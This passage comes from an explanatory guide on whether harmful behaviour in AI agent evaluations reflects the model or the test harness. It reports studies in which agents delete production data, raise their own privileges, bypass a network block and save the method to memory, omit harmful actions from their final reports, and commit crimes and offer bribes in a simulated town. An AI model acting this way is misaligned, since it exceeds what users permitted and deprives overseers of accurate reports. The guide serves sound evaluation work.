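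| Broader deletion after an error | An early call stays within the request, and a later one goes beyond it | It tends to take more risk when something blocks it |
| Repetition after success | The tool ran, and its success message reached the model before the next call | It does not reliably recognise when the work is done |

A single call can be both malformed and unauthorised, for example if it has an extra field and names the wrong snapshot to delete. The evaluator can check for this by removing the extra field and running the call in a disposable copy of the environment. If the call then deletes only what the user requested, the problem was the format.

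A written refusal does not show that a model behaved safely. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four objected in words but failed the study's test of their actions. In one published run, the agent refused, read the patient database several times and then tried to run code to remove the record. However, an agent failed the test if it made any tool call, even just to open the file, so the scores do not show that all four models tried to delete the record.

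### A deletion that recurred in every harness

Even a harmful deletion that succeeds may not show that a model tends to exceed its instructions, because the agent may have missed a danger. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of agent incidents and rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline in 108 replications. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, compares almost every replication with a matched control that keeps the task but removes the reported cause. Code then checks the environment to determine whether harm occurred.

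One replication recreates a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, when the user had forbidden changes. The software's tests use the live site's database, so running them wipes the site's records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Across all the replications, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, but in at most 1% of control sessions.

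These agents ran in the researchers' own agent loop, which might have caused some of the harm. To check, Wang and colleagues ran ten replications of destructive actions in two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. They ran each one three times per product, with approval prompts turned off.

| Harmful sessions | Codex CLI | Same model in the researchers' loop | Claude Code | Same model in the researchers' loop |
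|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying placeholder files, then deleting the originals | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nine other replications | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 1 of 27 |

In the deletion that recurred, the files' contents were in iCloud storage and the computer held only empty placeholders. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Because this happened in every session in both products and in the researchers' loop, a quirk of one harness probably doesn't explain it. The products lost no files in the matched controls, so the harm depended on the placeholders.

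The result also depends on the model. GPT-5.6-luna made the same mistake in 28 of 30 repeated sessions in the researchers' loop, but the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided it there. The repeated deletion is good evidence that the earlier models miss this hazard, but not of destructive intent, since they were trying to do what the user had asked.

The other nine replications are less conclusive because each had only three sessions per product. Zero harmful sessions out of three is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. For the nine together, the upper limit on the average rate is about 10%.

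### What a warning reveals

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would still cause harm if they had information about the hazard. They returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 sessions and had the same model choose again five times, either with the context unchanged or after a single edit.

In 53 sessions, a warning at least halved the harm whether it appeared early or just before the step, so the model had probably missed the danger. In another 42, the model took the harmful step in at least four of five repeats, and no edit halved the harm, including a warning just before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of those 42 sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15, and GPT-5.6-luna for none.

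The 42 sessions are much better evidence of a harmful tendency, because the models persisted even though they had the relevant information. An evaluator could test a blocked attempt the same way, by returning to that step and adding a clear statement that the user has not permitted the deletion. If the model still sends the call, missing information does not explain the behaviour.

Warnings worked better when they stated the consequence of the hazard. In tests that reran whole sessions, a note after each tool output stating the hazard and its consequence cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harm to 1 of 40 sessions. When the note stated only the fact, harm remained at 58%. A neutral note of the same length left harm between 83% and 98% across the five models, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement.

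### Errors that lead to broader action

When an error blocks a permitted action, an agent can turn to a forbidden one to finish its task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in an environment that simulated faults such as missing files, denied permissions and unavailable web pages. They defined 13 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including searching far beyond the task, bypassing access controls and making false reports. Of 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 included at least one instance of medium or high severity.

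Such behaviour appeared in 164 of 208 combinations of model, harness and behaviour. The paper also gives 173 of 221, which would fit one more pairing of a model with a harness. A combination counts even if the behaviour occurred only once, so the figure measures how widespread the behaviour was, not how often it occurred.

Jha and colleagues found 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000 in 406 successful runs without errors, compared with 66.8 in the runs with errors. The errors clearly provoked most of the harmful behaviour, but that does not make it a harness artifact. Jha and colleagues were studying how agents respond to errors, so removing the errors would remove what they meant to measure. The behaviour would be an artifact if it depended on something incidental, such as an unclear harness message for an ordinary fault.

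The choice of harness strongly affected some behaviours. In one task, the user asked for a summary of a file that the agent did not have permission to read, although it could obtain administrator rights without a password. In the study, GPT-5 raised its own privileges 14 times in 18 runs in Magentic-One, 6 times in Codex, and once in each of the two other harnesses. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that GPT-5 responds to denied access by raising its privileges. People could also disagree about whether this exceeded the user's wishes, since the user wanted the file's contents and the system let the agent obtain them.

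In a smaller test with Claude Code, an agent could not download a file, discovered a network block and stopped. The harness's goal mode, which keeps an agent working until it reaches a set goal, then prompted it to continue. The agent found a way round the block and saved the method in memory that later agents could use. An evaluator should report both that the model chose to bypass the block and that it did so only after the harness had overridden its decision to stop.

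ROGUE-AI gives a very different impression of how often errors escalate. Of 199 incidents that qualified for replication, the researchers attributed only two to an agent causing harm while trying to recover from an error. The difference arises partly because ROGUE-AI assigns each reported incident a single main cause, while Jha and colleagues also count risky behaviour that caused no damage, including failed attempts. For GPT-5, 58% to 85% of attempted behaviours succeeded, depending on the harness.

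Across all the models, agents omitted 41% of successful medium- or high-severity behaviours from their final reports, so an evaluator cannot rely on an agent to reveal that it went beyond the request.

### Repetition after success

Agents can also repeat themselves when nothing has gone wrong. Yu and colleagues gave each of their seven models the harmless task of calculating the average profit from a file. In one published run, the agent found the right answer early but kept sending identical code to recalculate it until it reached the ten-turn limit. No error occurred, so a strict validator or an unclear message can't explain the loop.

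The study describes similar repetition in several models, but its loop detector requires three identical calls in a row and flagged only Llama-3.1 on this task. These results come from one run of each of seven models, all now old, so they show that such loops happen but not how often.

The harness may be the cause even when there is no error. Yu and colleagues attribute the repetition to an agent loop that never checked whether the work was finished, but they did not add such a check and rerun the task. Something about Llama-3.1 probably contributed too, since the same loop did not produce flagged repetition in the other six models. In similar cases, the evaluator should confirm that the successful result reached the model.

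Repeating the calculation changed nothing, but repeating a request to delete the oldest backup could have removed another backup each time. Two agents with the same fault can therefore have very different records of harm.

### What Emergence World counted as a crime

In Emergence AI's simulation Emergence World, ten agents live in a virtual town for 15 days, where they can talk, vote, trade and commit crimes. The company ran one world for each of four models and a fifth with a mixture of models. Its web page on the study, *Emergence World*, reports 683 crimes in the Gemini 3 Flash world and none in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world. The page does not specify whether a crime means an attempt, an executed call or an effect.

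The developer's paper is clearer about its own count. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) counts only punches, thefts and acts of arson that succeeded. Each successful tool call should also have had an effect in the simulation, such as moving credits from one agent to another, but the count comes from the calls themselves, not from comparing the simulation before and after.

The web page probably uses the same rule, in which case rejected calls did not inflate its total, but the two documents do not establish this. The paper's text never gives the figure of 683, and it reports 237 crimes in the mixed world where the web page reports 352. They appear to describe the same runs, since both give 332 votes on 58 proposals in the Claude world, but neither explains the difference.

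The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It counts one act of intimidation among its 237 crimes, though its definition excludes intimidation, and it attributes 28 acts of arson to an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but neither document offers evidence that a harness fault produced the crimes.

Akkil and colleagues got a much larger number when they had a language model search the logs for violations. It flagged 1,018 actions in the Gemini world, including failed attempts and mentions of crimes, such as an agent noting in its memory that it had stolen credits. The paper does not use this total to measure crime.

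The prompt did give agents a reason to commit one of these crimes. According to the prompt, agents needed influence and punching was one way to gain it, but physical violence was a crime. Agents in every world received the same prompt, so it alone cannot explain why the Gemini world had hundreds of crimes and the Claude world had none. Removing punching from the prompt's list of ways to gain influence and rerunning the worlds would show how much the incentive contributed. Even if crime fell sharply, the original result would not be an artifact if the test was meant to measure whether agents follow rules they could gain by breaking.

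The results are still weak evidence about how any one agent would behave elsewhere. Agents reacted to one another and sometimes retaliated, so the crimes were not independent. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own world, but 0.4% in the mixed world. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 216 of its 237 crimes, while the third committed three. These three agents had different roles, so the model alone does not explain the pattern. Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and found the same general behaviour, but it published figures from only one run of each. It makes no causal claims about the models.

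In the simulation, counting only completed acts would hide some agents' willingness to propose corrupt deals. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, and no rejected tool call had prompted these offers. Across all five worlds, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote-buying deals and no completed bribes. In the failed deals, the promised payment never arrived, the other agent voted differently, or someone returned the money.

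## Repairing the harness and reporting the result

An evaluator who traces a behaviour to the harness still has to fix the fault without hiding what the model does. In the snapshot example, a validator rejected an extra "reason" field six times with the message "Invalid arguments". The repair has five steps:

1. Check every argument before the tool changes anything.
2. Name the faulty field in the error and state what the tool accepts.
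3. Return all the errors at once.
4. Cap the number of rejections in a row.
5. Log rejected calls separately from executed ones.

CLI Agent Spec's *Argument Validation Before Side Effects*, part of a design guide for command-line tools, illustrates the first step. A command deploys a new version of a program, then exits with an error because the Slack channel it was meant to notify has an invalid name. An agent that sees the error may run the whole command again and deploy twice. If the tool had checked the channel name first, the error would have meant that nothing had been deployed. The guide reserves one exit code for errors caught before the command changes anything. After any other failure, the agent should check what changed before it retries.

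For the snapshot tool, a better error message would read, "Field 'reason' is not allowed. Allowed field: snapshot_id (integer). Nothing was deleted." The message should describe the format but not list real snapshot IDs, because a confused agent might pick one and delete that snapshot.

Returning all the errors together saves attempts. If a call has three faults and the validator reports only the first one it finds, even a model that corrects each fault immediately needs four attempts, compared with two if all three errors are in one message.

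The cap should be the same for every model, since it largely determines how many attempts a model makes when it rarely gets the format right. A run that reaches the cap needs its own label, because the agent neither refused the task nor finished it.

### Rejecting a bad call or repairing it silently

A harness can also correct malformed tool calls. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that a call with a stray comma can fail under a strict parser and succeed under a permissive one. Tool-use scores therefore partly reflect the parsing policy.

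Repairing malformed tool-call arguments prevents many retry loops. In a proposed change to Docker's docker-agent, the developer trungutt (2026) notes that after a strict rejection the model wastes a turn repeating its mistake. The new code still parses strictly first, but if that fails, it tries four narrow fixes exactly where the arguments and the schema disagree. It logs each successful repair with the tool's name, so developers can track how often each model needs repairs for each tool.

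Without such a log, repair can hide a real weakness. A model that needs repairs in 30% of its calls looks as good as one that needs them in 1%, until someone connects both to a tool that does no repairs. If Ronacher is right about training, a tolerant harness may even have taught the model to make calls that need repair. The repair example in AI SDK Agents' *tool api tool call repair* avoids adding extra turns to the message history. This stops the model from copying its own mistake, but it also hides the mistake from an evaluator who reads only that history.

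A repaired call may also do something the model did not intend. The software library *agent-harness-rs 0.2.1* accepts a schema-guided repair only if the result passes a second validation, and otherwise restores the original arguments. This rule prevents half-repaired calls, but validation checks only a call's form. Suppose a model adds `"dry_run": true` to a delete call to preview the deletion, but the tool has no such field. If the harness drops unknown fields, the repaired call passes the second validation and deletes the records, and the log makes the model look reckless.

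The harness should repair less when mistakes would do more harm. It can safely change the text "17" to the number 17 in a delete call, because there is only one plausible reading. It should reject the call if a repair would drop a field, choose between values or affect more records. Broader repairs are usually harmless for tools that only read data.

In a safety test, the simplest policy is to reject every malformed call with a clear error, because every executed call is then one the model wrote. In a capability test, the evaluator can apply the same repairs to every model and publish how often each model needed them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) proposes a similar measure, the schema compliance rate, which is the share of a model's outputs that parse without the harness's help. Where the serving software supports constrained decoding, the evaluator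 can use it to avoid most malformed calls, but should report using it.

### How much a better interface changes

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when coding agents get similar abilities through different tools. Three models attempted 65 software repairs ten times with each of six toolsets, for 11,700 runs. The baseline was a command-line shell. Four toolsets added something to the shell: simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files; a search tool that takes plain-language queries; a tool for tracking hypotheses; or a scratchpad. The sixth replaced the shell with Python code.

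Each model solved a similar share of tasks with every toolset, but its consistency varied. In the test with ten attempts per task, the simple file tools raised the estimated chance that Qwen3-Coder-30B would solve a task nine times out of nine from 0.020 to 0.094, the 4.7-fold improvement that the paper emphasises. With 30 attempts per task, the chance rose from 0.027 to 0.087, or about 3.2-fold. The stronger models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained only 0.014 and 0.031 in the ten-attempt test.

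Python code was the most efficient interface, taking 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than the shell for similar solve rates. However, it was the least reliable interface for Qwen, the weakest model, lowering its chance of nine successes from 0.020 to 0.002.

The simple file tools also changed the errors that Qwen made:

| Average errors per run, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Shell only | Shell with simple file tools |
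|---|---|---|
| Malformed commands | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Edits that broke the program | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Wrong targets, such as files that don't exist | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Wrong-target errors nearly doubled. Xu and colleagues suggest that the file tools check their arguments more strictly, so mistakes that the shell let pass now produce errors. An evaluator who counted only these errors would think the better interface had made the model more careless. The fall in other errors may explain the gain in consistency, but the study did not test this directly.

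*Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found, with a system called ALIGN, that clearer feedback can also raise success rates. One of the paper's tests was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text. If an agent tries to open a container without first going to it, ALFWorld replies only "Nothing happens", and the agent may conclude that the container is empty.

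ALIGN uses language models to study failed runs on training tasks and write a wrapper around the environment. The wrapper explains the rules at the start and gives a reason when an action fails. It leaves the agent and the environment's own code unchanged. The researchers froze each wrapper before testing it on new tasks.

Across five agent designs using the small model Qwen2.5-7B, average success on ALFWorld rose from 11.6% to 57.3%, a gain of 45.67 points. The share of actions in runs of two or more consecutive invalid actions fell from 80.5% to 28.5%. The wrapper also helped a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which improved from 73.9% to 93.3%. On the other three benchmarks, which cover science tasks, online shopping and tool use, the average gains were only 6 to 10 points.

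Removing the explanation of the rules lowered ALFWorld success by an average of 6.7 points, while removing the improved replies lowered it by 31.8. This suggests that evaluators should fix error messages before writing longer instructions. Sigdel and Baral found no benefit from structured errors, but their model was less than a tenth the size and completed no tasks in any condition.

A helpful message can also give away how to do the task. ALIGN checked all 312 messages that its wrappers could add and found 21 that contained such advice, none of them in ALFWorld or the shopping test. Evaluators who rewrite error messages should make the same check. They also need to decide what the test is meant to measure. If ALFWorld is meant to measure planning, its vague replies produced many harness artifacts, but if it is meant to measure whether agents can discover hidden rules, the wrapper removes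 part of the test.

Repairs need testing too. When ALIGN ran without trying out its proposed changes in the environment, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 13% to 22–24% after one round, then fell to 0–1.5% in the next two.

### Checks before the first real run

An evaluator can find many faults before testing any model. The first check is to submit a known correct solution to each task and confirm that it passes. Anthropic recommends this check and mentions a fault it might have caught in tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. The tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that stopped at the target did worse than models that ignored it. A reference solution that reached the target exactly would have failed, revealing the mismatch.

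Known correct solutions can fail a benchmark's tests. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) reports that only 454 of the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, the fixes that human developers wrote and accepted, passed at first. After the team downloaded the official test environments again, 481 passed. Some of the remaining failures came from the company's network settings. In ten runs outside that network, 491 patches passed every time, two passed nine times, and seven always failed, for an average pass rate of 98.56%.

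FeatBench, which asks agents to add features to existing programs, was much worse. Its reference patches passed only 37.31% of the time across five runs. One project accounted for about a third of the tasks and failed every time, apparently because of a build problem. After the team repaired the environments, the reference patches passed 83.33% of the time and GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.03%.

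The team then tried keeping only the 112 of the 156 tasks whose reference patches had passed all five runs. This raised the average pass rate to 98.66% but discarded more than a quarter of the benchmark. The team got better results by moving to a more reliable test platform and fixing problems with memory limits, missing software and test selection. The final version kept 155 tasks, and its reference patches passed 99.81% of the time.

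The team also recommends running an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. But in some safety tests, doing nothing is the correct behaviour, so the evaluator should write down the expected score for each task in advance.

The second check is that an invalid destructive call changes nothing. For the snapshot tool, the evaluator sends a real identifier with an invented field and compares the snapshots before and after the call. The evaluator then repeats the call with the invented field removed, which should delete exactly one snapshot. Without this second call, a tool that never deletes anything would pass.

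The third check uses a scripted agent, a short program that sends prewritten replies in place of a model. For each tool, it sends one invalid call and then a corrected one. If the tool deletes something, the harness should record two attempts, one executed call and one deletion. The replies should be raw text in each tested model's own format, because a script that sends structured calls would bypass the parser.

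The scripted agent should also submit the reference solutions through the agent harness. The Centre for Software Excellence found that OpenHands had copied each SWE-bench program to a new folder, while the tests still ran the original copy, so a model could have written a perfect fix and still failed. Submitting the reference patch through OpenHands would have revealed the problem, but applying it directly to the original folder would not have.

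### The CORE-Bench correction

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a scorer will accept every correct answer. Anthropic's account of CORE-Bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%, combines a change of harness with corrections to the grading. The benchmark's developers separated the two in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025 after Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic sent them new results. The percentages imply these task counts:

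| Setup for Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, original grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, original grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

About two-thirds of the increase came from changing the harness. The rest came from regrading eight tasks as correct and removing one that depended on a dataset no longer online. Adding eight passes to 35 would give 43, not 42, so either one of the eight had already passed or the removed task had.

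Some grading errors came from how the developers set the permitted range for each answer. They ran each task three times and calculated the range from the variation between runs. When all three runs gave identical results, the range left no room for small rounding differences. The best agents scored only about 20% when the developers built the benchmark, so few agent runs got far enough to expose faults like this.

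Switching to Claude Code did not help every model. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 51.1% in the original harness to 42.2% in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44.4% to 62.2%. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is much too large to be explained that way.

Correcting only some results can also distort a comparison. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has 49 entries and gives a manually corrected score for only one, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness still has its original score of 62.2%, or 28 of 45 tasks. If the grader had wrongly failed Sonnet on all eight regraded tasks, its corrected score would be 36 of 44, or 81.8%. If the grader had wrongly failed it on none of them, removing the impossible task would give 28 of 44, or 63.6%. The real gap between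 the models could therefore be anywhere from about 14 to 32 points, while the leaderboard shows 33.

Selective repair is even more dangerous in safety tests. A developer who looks for harness faults only in runs where its own model seems harmful will find false alarms but never missed harm. Every correction will make the model look safer, even if the developer judges each run honestly. The evaluator should write down the rule for each repair and apply it to every model's runs, including those with welcome results.

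Evaluators can regrade stored transcripts with a corrected scorer, but they need to rerun every model in the comparison after changing a validator or error message, because that change would have affected what the agent did next.

### Scoring runs that end in errors

Some runs crash before they produce anything complete to score, and how the evaluator handles them can change the result. By default, Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, stops the whole evaluation at the first error. The evaluator can let it continue, but the runs with errors then get no score.

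UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs. One answer is right, one is wrong, the third run has an error, and the model grading the fourth returns an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only two runs have scores. If the third run had crashed while the agent was working, the evaluator could have used `score_on_error` to score the agent's partial work. If the scorer marked that work wrong, accuracy would be 1/3.

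Excluding runs that hit errors is fairly harmless if the errors are random, but an agent's behaviour can cause them. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10 of 100 runs, and five of those actions crash the environment. If the evaluator excludes the crashed runs, the measured harm rate is 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, instead of 10%.

Retrying the crashed runs until they finish produces the same 5.3% on average, because each retry gives the agent another chance to behave well. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of this problem for Inspect's `retry_on_error` option and advises checking whether the results of retried runs differ from the others. Inspect keeps a record of the original errors. In a safety test, the evaluator should also check the effects of the first attempt, since a later success doesn't undo them.

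If nobody can determine what happened in the excluded runs, the evaluator can publish a range. With x harmful runs among n scored ones and m excluded, the harm rate across all runs lies between

x / (n + m) and (x + m) / (n + m)

For example, if 4 of 80 scored runs are harmful, the rate is 5%. If another 20 runs have no score, the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

The `score_on_error` option can narrow this range, but only if the scorer works on incomplete runs. A scorer that reads the agent's final message may fail when there isn't one, and Inspect then records no score. A scorer that reads an effect ledger can still find a deletion that happened before the crash. If it finds none, that shows only that the agent had done no recorded harm before it stopped.

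Refusals need a separate rule. When a provider's content filter stops a reply, Inspect lets the run continue by default and scores whatever the agent produced. The `fail_on_refusal` option turns the refusal into an error, which normally removes the run from the score. The same refusal could therefore count as a safe run in one evaluation and be left out of another.

Averages over repeated attempts can hide missing scores too. If an agent attempts a task twice and one attempt is correct but the other has no score, Inspect's default average is 1.0 and its count of unscored tasks is zero. The evaluator has to count unscored attempts before averaging. When evaluators change a score afterwards, Inspect also lets them mark it as "excluded" or "zeroed", which makes the decision easier for others to review.

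### What to publish

A reader can judge whether a finding depends on the harness only if the evaluator discloses how the test worked.

| What to report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, agent harness, serving software and scorer | Whether two results come from the same setup |
| Tool schemas, error messages and rules for repairing calls | Whether the format could have caused the failures |
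| Retry rules, step limits and time limits | Whether the harness created or cut short a loop |
| Attempts, executed calls and effects for each model | Whether repeated calls did any harm |
| Excluded, retried and crashed runs, with reasons | How much the missing runs could change the result |
| Results before and after each repair | How much of the finding depended on the fault |

Zhang and colleagues propose putting much of this information in a "Harness Card", which also covers how the harness manages context and when a person must approve an action. They recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, because a description of one harness cannot show how much it affected the score.

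One study tested three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, running each pairing twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. However, the study used models with similar scores and harnesses that differed a lot, which favours a large harness effect. It also counted six reversals in the order of two models, out of nine comparisons, but three of those depend on a gap of half a point, which is a single run out of 200.

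After a repair, the evaluator should give the harness a new version number and either rerun the older models or list their scores separately. Zhu and colleagues liken this to tests of graphics processors, where people don't compare scores from different reference systems.

The original results remain useful after a repair. In the worked example with models A and B, someone planning to use model A with the strict validator needs the original counts, because those loops will happen in practice. Someone asking whether model A is more inclined to delete things needs the counts from the lenient validator and a record of what each model deleted.
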